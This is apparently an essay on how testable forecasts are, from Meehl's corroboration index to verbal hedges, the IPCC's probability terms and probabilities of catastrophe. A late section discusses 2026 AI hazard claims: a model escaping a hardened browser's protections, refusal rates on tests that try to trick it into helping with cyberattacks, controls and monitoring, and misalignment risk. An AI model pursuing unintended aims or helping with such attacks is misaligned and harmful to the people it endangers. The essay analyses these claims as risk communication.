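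For a correlation, the midpoint is 0, so this blind guess is the null hypothesis that Meehl thought was almost always false. When the observed correlation is 0.4, the guess scores 0.80, not far below the 0.855 for the theory that predicted 0.1 to 0.3. When the correlation is 0.3, the size Meehl assumed for crud, the guess scores 0.85. In a field where most correlations are weak, a psychologist could build an excellent record by always predicting no relationship.

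The same thing happens with dates. Suppose everyone accepts a Spielraum from 2028 to 2100 for some event, and it happens in 2045. A forecaster who predicted it would happen by the end of 2049 was right and scores 0.70, but one who picked 2064 only because it is the middle year was wrong by 19 years and scores higher, at 0.74.

Meehl's rescaling doesn't fix this. On the rescaled index, the midpoint guess averages 0.5 and can't fall below 0, while a correct directional prediction scores 0. The guess still does better, as it would under any other formula that stretches or shifts the scores without changing their order.

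Almost anyone who predicts a range can improve their score by predicting its midpoint instead. The score rises whenever the outcome lies inside the range or misses it by less than half the Spielraum. The theorist who predicted a correlation above 0 and scored 0.50 would have scored 0.95 by predicting exactly 0.5, although nothing in the theory implied that number. So a theorist who knows only that the correlation is positive has an incentive to claim more precision than the theory supports.

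The fault lies in how Meehl combined the two parts. A narrower interval is more likely to miss, which should discourage forecasters from claiming too much. But when the Spielraum is wide, the penalty for a miss is too small to offset the gain from narrowing the interval.

A different calculation can fix much of this and keep Meehl's idea that near misses count. It subtracts from 1 the share of the Spielraum that is at least as close to the tolerated interval as the outcome was, instead of multiplying closeness by intolerance. For the theory that predicted 0.1 to 0.3, an outcome of 0.4 missed by 0.1. The values from 0 to 0.4 are at least that close and make up a fifth of the Spielraum, so the theory scores 0.80.

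| Prediction | Observed correlation | Meehl's index | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.80 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

If outcomes are spread evenly over the Spielraum, a repaired score of 0.80 means that a prediction would do at least as well by luck one time in five. A blind guess averages 0.5, and a correct directional prediction scores 0.5 because it would be right by luck half the time. The near miss still scores higher than the correct directional prediction, as Meehl wanted, but the prediction with the wrong sign no longer does. Forecasters can still benefit from naming a single value, and removing that incentive requires a score based on their own probabilities.

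### Several weak predictions at once

Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, agreed with Meehl that a single directional success is weak evidence, but blamed the directional prediction, not the significance test. Following David Lykken and André Kukla, he proposed that a theory should make many directional predictions. Psychological experiments are often complicated enough to allow this. A theory might predict that a treatment will help anxious people more than calm ones, that it will help both groups more after a month than after a week, and that a placebo will produce no such pattern. If all or most of these predictions succeed, the theory has passed a reasonably hard test, even though each prediction was easy to satisfy on its own.

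Meehl's complaint about seven successes and three failures doesn't apply to a theory that gets ten out of ten. A better objection to such a theory is that, because of the crud factor, its predictions may not be independent. If a theory predicts that one group will do better on ten tests of school achievement, and the group does better on the first, it will probably do better on most of the rest whether or not the theory has any merit.

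The table gives the chance that a worthless theory succeeds when its ten results are independent and when each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each prediction on its own has a 50% chance of succeeding.

| Correct predictions out of ten | Independent results | Results correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 9 or more | 1% | 18% |
| 7 or more | 17% | 36% |

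Even when results are correlated, ten successes out of ten are much harder to get by luck than one, and Leventhal is right that such a record is some evidence. Its strength depends on how closely the results are correlated, which researchers can often estimate from earlier data. Predictions add the most evidence when they would be surprising together, for example when a treatment is predicted to raise one score and lower another that usually rises with it.

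Meehl's index doesn't account for any of this. Ten correct directional predictions have an average index of 0.5, the same as a single correct one. To give the theory proper credit, we would have to treat the ten as a single prediction about ten things. That prediction allows only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of directions, so its intolerance is above 0.999.

### Theories that predict only an order

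Nick Broers objected in 2021 that most psychological theories are verbal, and that a verbal theory can at best predict an order, for example that one group will score higher than another. If so, Meehl was asking for numerical ranges that psychologists had no way to derive. A theorist who invents a range to satisfy him isn't testing the theory, because a failed prediction would refute only the invented range.

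Meehl had anticipated this objection. He thought psychologists should be more optimistic about what weak theories can predict. His example from physics was Wien's law for the radiation of hot bodies, which gave the rough form of a curve when the theory was too weak to supply its values. A theory may also imply that one quantity is larger than another, that a curve changes direction somewhere, or that two numbers calculated from different observations should agree. He had used the last of these in his own research, with a theory that couldn't predict either number but implied that they would be equal.

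Predicting an order can also be risky if the order is long enough. Two groups can be ordered in only two ways, so a guess is right half the time. Six groups can be ordered in 720 ways, so a theory that predicts the whole order correctly has done something remarkable, even without predicting a number. Broers's objection is therefore strongest against theories that compare only two things. Many theories do only that, though their proponents could often predict more.

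Meehl admitted to an "uneasy feeling" that if psychologists could derive stronger predictions, they would have done it more often by then. He thought they hadn't because people don't work hard at something difficult and unfamiliar when they think their present methods are working, especially if those methods bring publications and tenure. This may be true, but it doesn't prove that psychologists could derive stronger predictions. He also conceded that some interesting theories couldn't yet be tested, and thought it arguably wrong to spend public money pretending that they could.

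### When a failure says little

Meehl complained in 1978 that an investigator who welcomes a successful prediction, but won't necessarily give up the theory when a prediction fails, seems to be playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Deborah Mayo, in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, calls this complaint a confusion of logic. A success can be good evidence for an effect even if a failure would not have been evidence against it, because the test may have had little chance of detecting the effect.

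Mayo's example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight as Einstein's theory predicted. Popper admired Einstein for risking refutation. Mayo replies that if the astronomers had found no bending, they would rightly have blamed the difficulty of measuring such a small effect.

Mayo doesn't argue in terms of odds, but they illustrate her point. Suppose an experiment has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. A positive result multiplies the odds that the effect exists by 4, because it is four times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. A negative result multiplies them by about 0.84, a much smaller change, because it is nearly as likely if the effect is real (80%) as if it isn't (95%). So the investigator can consistently treat the positive result as evidence for the effect and give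 the negative one little weight.

Meehl's best reply is in his advice on sample sizes. He urged researchers to use samples large enough to give at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect they predict. A negative result would then cut the odds that the effect exists to about a tenth of what they were. An investigator who ignored such a result would deserve Meehl's complaint. But if the sample was small, the investigator should have told readers beforehand that a failure wouldn't count for much.

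Mayo's criticism also applies to the index, which ignores how good the experiment was. Suppose the observed correlation of 0.4 came from a study of 10 people. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the theory that predicted 0.1 to 0.3 may well be right. With 1,000 people, the plausible range is about 0.35 to 0.45, and the theory is almost certainly wrong. The theory scores 0.855 in both cases.

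Meehl ignored the margin of sampling error because it shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough people even a trivial miss would look very large beside it. But he could have avoided this problem by reporting both the margin and the index. The index measures how far the observed value was from the prediction, and the margin is needed to tell whether the miss is due to the theory or the sample.

### Comparison with a likelihood ratio

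Statisticians usually compare two theories with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one theory is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Calculating this ratio for the correlation example requires knowing how probable the different correlations are under each theory, not just which ones it allows.

Suppose the theory that predicts "above 0" treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and someone who knows nothing treats all values from −1 to 1 as equally likely. If the theory that predicts "between 0.1 and 0.3" gives no probability to anything outside that range, an observed value of 0.4 refutes it and its likelihood is zero. A more cautious version would put a bell curve around 0.2, and the result would then depend on the curve's width. The table uses a narrow band around the observed value, from 0.395 to 0.405.

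| Theory | Probability of landing in the band | Ratio to knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 0.5% | 1 |
| Above 0 | 1% | 2 |
| Around 0.2, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.003% | about 1/180 |
| Around 0.2, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.54% | about 1.1 |
| Around 0.2, standard deviation 0.2 | 1.2% | about 2.4 |

With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% of the curve lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a fair reading of what the theorist claimed. The theory then does far worse than knowing nothing. It does better than "above 0" only if at least 46% of the curve lies outside the predicted range, and no width gives it an advantage of more than about 1.2 to 1. On the index, however, the theory scores 0.855 and "above 0" scores 0.50.

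The likelihood ratio is the better guide to whether a theory is true as stated. It also avoids rewarding a blind guesser, who gets a ratio of 1 for spreading the probability evenly and a ratio of 0 for wrongly predicting exactly 0. The ratio rewards a successful narrow prediction more than the index does. If the observed correlation had been 0.2, it would have been about eight times as likely under the version with a standard deviation of 0.05 as under "above 0", while their index scores would have been 0.90 and 0.50.

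Meehl instead asked whether a theory that has turned out false is close enough to the truth to be worth amending. A likelihood ratio can help answer this only if someone writes down the amended theory and calculates its likelihood too. The ratio also compares only the theories that people have thought of. Meehl thought that for most findings in the softer parts of psychology, a group of faculty or graduate students could think of a dozen plausible alternative explanations in a morning, and that finding a positive correlation would also support any of them that predicted one.

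## How verbal hedges differ from stated ranges

Psychoanalysts can find explanations even more easily than Meehl's graduate students could. Meehl (1998) observed that the mind is ingenious enough to explain almost anything, and that an analyst interpreting a dream or a slip of the tongue has far too many unknowns for the number of equations. In his simple model, an interpretation combines a need, a defence that disguises it, and an object (the person or thing at which the patient directs the need). With 20 needs, 20 defences and 40 objects, the analyst can choose from 16,000 interpretations.

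Suppose each interpretation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting a given slip. On average 16 will fit, and if they are independent, the chance that none does is about one in nine million. So finding one that fits is hardly a reason to believe it. The analyst would take a real risk by choosing one interpretation and using it to predict the next slip, because a worthless one would fit only one time in 1,000.

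The analyst at least has to think of an interpretation. A forecaster can get the same protection from failure with the single word "could".

### Why a wide range can be wrong and "could" can't

Suppose three people forecast how many of a country's hospitals will shut down next year because of cyberattacks, and all three accept a Spielraum of 0 to 100.

| Forecast | Share of the Spielraum allowed | Outcomes that would contradict it |
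|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 hospitals | 5% | Fewer than 20 or more than 25 |
| 10 to 70 hospitals | 60% | Fewer than 10 or more than 70 |
| "Attacks could shut down many hospitals" | 100% | None |

If attackers shut down four hospitals, both numerical forecasts are wrong and the verbal one isn't. If they shut down 22, all three forecasters may claim success. A range like 10 to 70 is wide, which people often mistake for vagueness. Whoever gave it admitted to a lot of uncertainty but still risked being wrong. Its intolerance on Meehl's index is 0.4, compared with zero for the verbal forecast.

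"X could happen" is consistent with X happening and with X not happening, so nobody can refute it by waiting to see what happens. If a dam fails, then it could fail, and if it stands for a century, perhaps it could have failed anyway. The claim can still be false, so it isn't a tautology. For example, an engineer might show that the dam could not fail in any flood the valley can produce.

On a single day, a 70% chance of rain allows for both wet and dry weather, just as "it could rain" does. But if a forecaster gives a 70% chance on each of 100 days, and the days are independent, between about 61 and 79 of them should be wet, and a count of 40 would show that something was wrong with the forecasts. A forecaster who says 100 times that it "could rain" hasn't given a number to compare with the count. Forecasters may still be unable to produce a reliable number for a catastrophe.

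People hear different probabilities in the same phrase. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, gives examples in his slides *How much better can we get*. "It could happen" can mean anything from 2% to 56%, "a real possibility" anything from 22% to 89%, and "risky" anything from 11% to 83%. Someone who calls a disaster "a real possibility" can therefore claim to have warned of it if it happens, and to have said only that it was possible if it doesn't.

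*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* observes that most published forecasts are vague about both the event and its likelihood, and scores them by the probabilities that can be inferred from them. But the forecaster didn't choose the inferred probability, and can always say that the critic misunderstood.

### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his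 colleagues had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. The odds of an attack they gave ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. They had reviewed the text together and agreed on the sentence, but they disagreed about how likely an attack was.

No attack came in 1951. The most relaxed member had put the chance of that outcome at 80% and the most worried at 20%, so it favoured the first estimate over the second by four to one. It did not support or undermine the sentence they had both approved, because that sentence was equally compatible with an invasion.

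Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided that the evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions and that readers couldn't make use of them. They then started from the odds instead and used only five grades. Kent gave each grade as a central figure with a margin, which works out as follows.

| Phrase | Range of probabilities |
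|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for a 15% chance, and Kent told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four, although its row centres on 30%. But it turns a hedge into a stated range. If analysts called 100 unrelated events "probable" and only 40 happened, readers could use the table to show that the analysts had been wrong.

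Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events to which nobody could honestly give odds, and he insisted that writers never modify it. He listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms. A writer who uses the word this way admits ignorance, and a reader who knows the rule won't mistake the statement for a forecast. "Serious possibility" breaks the rule because the adjective suggests high odds without giving any.

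Intelligence staff used some verbal hedges in different senses. Kent found that specialists who interpreted aerial photographs would call a building a "possible" missile site, for example, when that was more likely than any other use, which was close to what he meant by "probable". David Wark's survey of how intelligence staff used such words, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

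Writers also combine hedges. Kent counted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so "we believe it likely" would strictly mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. He knew that writers almost never intend this. They add "we believe" out of modesty, and the reader has to guess whether it changes the odds.

Vague wording can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) retells how the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted this said he had expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

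### How readers interpret the climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, went further than Kent could and published a scale of seven terms, each with a range of probabilities. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A critic could in principle collect enough of the panel's "likely" findings to check whether about two thirds or more had turned out right.

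Many readers don't know the scale or don't use it. Juanchich (2020) reports that some people think an "unlikely" event has a 5% chance and others think it has a 50% chance, which is well outside the panel's range. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a test of the scale on about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of them interpreted the terms as the IPCC does. Most people's interpretations were too close to 50%, which made them too low for the high-probability terms and too high for the low-probability ones. One of the researchers said that people's opinions affected their answers.

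Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of people who read the terms as the IPCC intended from 27% to 40%, though most still read them differently. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range with each term and let authors narrow it where the data allowed. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for example, an author with good data could write "likely (65%–75%)", which would be a riskier claim because its tolerated interval is smaller.

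Verbal hedges can also create impressions that defining them on a probability scale does not prevent. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports that, in a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the UN climate panel's terms made people think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were extreme.

A more basic difficulty is what the panel's percentages measure. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023), the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that they show only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 1. He rejects reading them as long-run frequencies or as degrees of belief, because the panel calculates some with frequentist statistics and others with Bayesian statistics. If he is right, a critic who found that only half of the "likely" findings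 were true couldn't be sure of having refuted the panel. A stated range is easy to test only if forecasters also explain what it measures.

### "Possible" and language models

"Possible" seems to be the most ambiguous of the common terms. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, gives a range of 17% to 89% for it, with an average of 42%. But Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that in earlier research some people took "possible" to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50%, so an average describes few of them.

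The review also reports that people read the same word as a higher probability when the consequences are severe and as a lower one when the event is rare. A catastrophe is both severe and rare, so the two effects work against each other, and someone who writes that a technology "could" kill millions can't easily predict what probability readers will infer.

Language models now write and summarise many of these sentences. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to rate each of 11 terms, such as "possible", from 0 to 100 ten times, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people and mostly gave similar, though slightly higher, numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. Answers also varied most between models for "possible".

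When the researchers asked for a short explanation with each number, most models became more consistent with themselves but agreed less with each other. In another test, the researchers gave a model a number, asked it for a matching phrase, and later asked what number that phrase meant. Most models gave a number near the original, but a few did no better than chance.

A model can agree with people about what a word means and still use it inaccurately. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human interpretations of 115 expressions and used them to score the doubts that models expressed about their own answers. They tested two older models on four sets of questions each. The models' words helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in seven of the eight cases, but did worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics.

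The researchers then assigned each expression a number based on how often a model was right when it used that expression. If answers with "probably" are right 90% of the time, "probably" means about 90% from that model, whatever it means to people. Once someone has fixed the number, the model's next thousand answers can show that the number is wrong. This test works because there are plenty of questions with known answers, but few of them are about catastrophes.

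### What rounding to words costs

A fair test of verbal categories should measure how much accuracy forecasters lose by using them. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its 1,832 forecasters gave numerical probabilities on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

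The researchers first gave every forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a verbal category and scored it again.

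They tried three scales: the seven categories that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, three levels for low, moderate and high confidence, and two categories for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. The table shows how much each scale worsened the average score.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
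| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 12% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the best 2% each year. Their losses look extreme partly because their scores were so good to begin with. If one of them gives an event a 3% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0009. Rounded to two categories, the 3% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is 69 times worse. A few cases like this inflate the average, but even the median loss for superforecasters was 142% with two categories.

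The top row shows that the least skilled group also did worse on average with coarser categories. This counts against one popular defence of vagueness, which is that if ordinary people are overconfident, coarser categories might improve their forecasts by making the extreme ones more moderate.

With the seven categories, however, most forecasters lost less than 1%, so the results count much more against "we judge" than against a table like Kent's. The loss from real words is probably larger than the experiment suggests, because rounding to the midpoint assumes that every reader knows the category and converts it correctly, which Budescu's volunteers clearly did not do.

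Where the categories begin and end matters a lot for rare events. The official categories are narrow at the extremes, with the lowest covering 1% to 5%. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal categories instead, the superforecasters' average loss rose from 6% to 40%. The lowest equal category runs from 0 to about 14%, so forecasts of 0.1% and 10% for a disaster that might kill millions of people would both become 7%, even though one is a hundred times the other.

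The study acknowledges its limits. The forecasters all gave numbers, with no randomly assigned group using words instead. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so it would be a stretch to conclude that people can distinguish 5% from 10% for something that may happen in 2050.

### Three hazard claims from 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities, defines this level. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended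 targets given only a general goal.

The claim contains both a hedge and a threshold. The hedge is about the evidence OpenAI had that day, so nothing Astra did afterwards could contradict it. If later tests had shown that the model was well below Critical, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it hadn't known this on 7 August. To refute the hedge, a critic would have to show that the August results had already settled the question, for example because Astra had failed at much easier tasks. The opposite claim, that Astra was certainly below Critical, would have been far riskier.

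OpenAI's wording then became firmer. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did. An independent team could refute that conclusion by giving Astra the right tools and a varied set of well-defended systems, and showing that it failed on nearly all of them and couldn't carry out a new kind of attack either.

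The threshold itself is vague, though, because it doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections, gained full control of a hardened operating system, and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on 20 recently disclosed ones. A sceptic could accept these impressive results and still question whether they amount to many critical systems. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic had already called the level below Critical "pretty vague" and Critical itself extremely high.

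The September announcement also contains both a hedge and a number. OpenAI believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It isn't clear what would contradict this, since a serious attack might show that the safeguards were inadequate or might just be bad luck, given the risk that remained. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who could run the same tests could check those figures.

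Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The words alone don't give a probability or a time period, and "risk" can refer to the chance of harm, its size, or both. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so a writer could move from one term to the other without changing the estimate.

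Suppose "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and "low" meant 1%. A year without disaster would have a 99.9% chance under the first and 99% under the second, so it would hardly distinguish them. A disaster would favour "low" by ten to one, but it wouldn't strictly contradict either. Almost no event could therefore refute a forecast that used only these words.

The change has some content, because it means Anthropic considers the risk greater than before. Evidence could count against that view, for instance if newer models broke their instructions less often than older ones given the same opportunities and the same power to do damage. But the prediction is only directional, like those Meehl complained about. A reader can't tell from the two words whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

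The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI progress may plateau, accelerate rapidly, or do something in between. It is hard to think of an outcome this excludes, other than AI systems getting worse. The claim does contradict anyone who is sure of a plateau or sure of an acceleration, and a good argument that one of them is impossible would refute it, but no rate of progress over the next few years would.

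The report could have made its range testable by defining the terms and giving each part a probability. For example, it could have given a 20% chance of a plateau, defined as improvement at less than a quarter of the present rate on some agreed measure. A plateau would then favour the report by ten to one over a forecaster who had given it 2%. The report may lack such numbers because experts disagreed and found it hard to settle on them.

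### When a hedge is the right choice

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and they would have good reason to. Someone who had never heard of either candidate in a foreign election might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with little to support it. Intelligence analysts use "confidence" for this difference, although they don't always keep it separate from probability. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2017 assessment of whether Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that he had, but the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought this less likely or merely had weaker evidence.

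An analyst who knows very little has good reason to say more about the evidence, but should still give a number. For example, the analyst can put the chance somewhere between 5% and 60% and explain why. That range is wide enough to show how little the analyst knows, and it still rules out the view that the event is nearly certain.

Critics of numbers also worry about false precision. In a textbook on intelligence quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Mark Lowenthal asked what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The tournament suggests that Lowenthal was too pessimistic about how finely people can judge questions a few months ahead. He may well be right about distant catastrophes, but a forecaster who can't distinguish 60% from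 70% can still give a range, such as 50% to 80%.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to the usual fear. But having to produce numerical estimates themselves made people's overconfidence worse, especially among the poorer forecasters. This is an argument for training the people who write forecasts, and perhaps for leaving numbers out when they are untrained.

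Kent's colleagues, whom he disparagingly called the "poets", had another objection. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". They liked phrases such as "may well" because a writer sometimes wants to suggest odds that the evidence wouldn't support if the writer stated them outright. Kent thought this was fudging, but he conceded that there were probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers would miss a carefully chosen meaning anyway. Budescu's results support this last point, since 60% of people disagreed with the IPCC's scale even with the numbers in front of them.

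The best defence of hedging is that a warning may not be a prediction. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, a responsible official should give the warning, even though the loss will not occur 49 times out of 50. It would be a mistake to count those 49 warnings as failed forecasts.

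OpenAI's "cannot rule out" makes sense as a warning of this kind. In the same announcement, the company said it was isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks, monitoring the model for risky actions, and pausing work that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. Waiting for proof that Astra was Critical would have meant developing a dangerous model under weaker controls.

Someone who defends a hedge as a precaution against an unlikely harm can't also count it as a successful prediction when the harm occurs. An official who warns whenever the chance of harm is 2% should expect to be right about once in fifty warnings, so being right once shows no special insight. Warnings would be more useful if they included the probability that triggers them. Had OpenAI said that it tightens controls once it sees at least a 10% chance that a model is Critical, outsiders could eventually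 count how many of those models turned out to be Critical. If none of the first 50 did, they would have good reason to think the company was tightening controls at probabilities well below 10%.

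## What could refute a probability of catastrophe

Counting would work in that last example because OpenAI assesses one model after another. Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can check a 10% chance of it by counting how often it happens.

Meehl's tolerated intervals are sets of outcomes that someone could observe, such as 10 to 70 hospitals shutting down. "A 10 to 25% chance of human extinction by 2100" looks like the same kind of claim, but its range consists of probabilities. In 2100 humanity will either be extinct or not, and the forecast allows both. Its tolerated interval is therefore the whole Spielraum, and its intolerance is 0. It would be a mistake to divide the 15 percentage points between 10 and 25 by 100 and give the forecast an intolerance of 0.85, because nobody will ever observe the probability itself. (Meehl wrote about scientific theories, and nobody seems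 to have applied his term to forecasts of catastrophe, so this use of it is a reconstruction.)

The same range would exclude some outcomes if it applied to many events. If an engineer says that 100 unconnected dams all have the same 10 to 25% chance of failing this century, then between about 5 and 34 of them should fail. A count of 2 or 60 would show that the engineer was wrong.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks what outcome would show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong, where P(doom) is an informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The forecaster can point to the other 70% if AI goes well and to the 30% if it goes badly. The essay lists estimates from 0%, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 95–100%, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It dismisses Andreessen's 0% as a logical impossibility, but 0% and 100% are the only estimates that a single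 outcome could contradict.

No number of observations can logically contradict a probability between 0 and 1. A fair coin can land heads 20 times in a row, though only about once in a million attempts. Popper accepted this, but proposed that scientists treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. If they can reproduce such a result, they should treat the probability estimate as false. For example, an experimenter who keeps getting 20 heads in a row should conclude that the coin is biased. Scientists can't test a probability of extinction this way, because nobody can reproduce an extinction.

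In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk (2018) holds that forecasters who state probabilities should agree in advance how to test them. The tests he describes work like a bet at the forecaster's own odds. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, a critic who stakes $1 has at most a 5% chance of ending up with $20 or more, so the two could agree that the forecast fails if this happens. If the forecast is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, a $1 bet on survival returns only $1.11 if humanity survives. Survival would refute a forecast by this test only if the forecaster had put the chance of extinction at 95% or more. The forecast would also need a date, because without one extinction could still come later.

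### How much a safe year shows

Suppose a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has the same chance, h, of happening each year. The chance of n safe years in a row is then (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 20 safe years | Safe years needed before survival becomes less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Twenty years without a catastrophe would count against a forecast of a 10% yearly chance, and would favour a rival forecast of 0.1% over it by about eight to one. But twenty safe years are to be expected if the yearly chance is 1%. A critic would need 299 safe years to reject that forecast at the usual 5% level.

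Many forecasts give one probability for a long period, which makes survival even less informative. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by the end of a century at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. Their chances of a safe century are 90% and 99.9%, so surviving it multiplies the odds of the first forecast against the second by only 0.90. Someone who initially found the forecasts equally credible would still give the first a 47% chance of being the right one.

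The yearly chance may also change. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it can do most scientific research without help doesn't expect a disaster before then, so safe years until that point don't count against their view. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* accepts Bayesian reasoning but uses this point to argue that another safe year fits an optimistic theory of AI as well as a pessimistic one, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1. On this view, even a thousand safe years would barely change people's opinions.

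Years without a catastrophe can count against a pessimist's forecast. If a pessimist gives a 1% chance of catastrophe every year starting now, a thousand safe years would favour someone who thinks there is no danger by about 23,000 to one. The objection that safe years can't count against a forecast works only against pessimists who put nearly all the danger in the future. They ought to say what they expect to happen before a catastrophe, so that critics have something they can check sooner.

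The essay also argues that the same news can raise one person's probability of catastrophe and lower another's. Suppose a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws. A pessimist may take this as a sign that AI is becoming harder to control, while an optimist may take it as a warning that will lead governments to regulate AI in time. Neither is unreasonable, but they disagree about whether governments will act, which they can find out within a few years.

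A probability of extinction can be based on evidence other than past extinctions. Astronomers tracking an asteroid could revise the chance of an impact every night, and their estimates would converge even if nothing of its size had ever hit the Earth. They could do this because they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no theory that connects today's observations to the catastrophe nearly as well.

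### Scoring rules and calibration

There are two common ways to score probability forecasts. The Brier score, which the Good Judgment Project used, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For this score, the table uses natural logarithms and reverses the sign, so that lower numbers are better in every column.

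| Forecast chance of catastrophe | Brier, if it doesn't happen | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic penalty, if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic penalty, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

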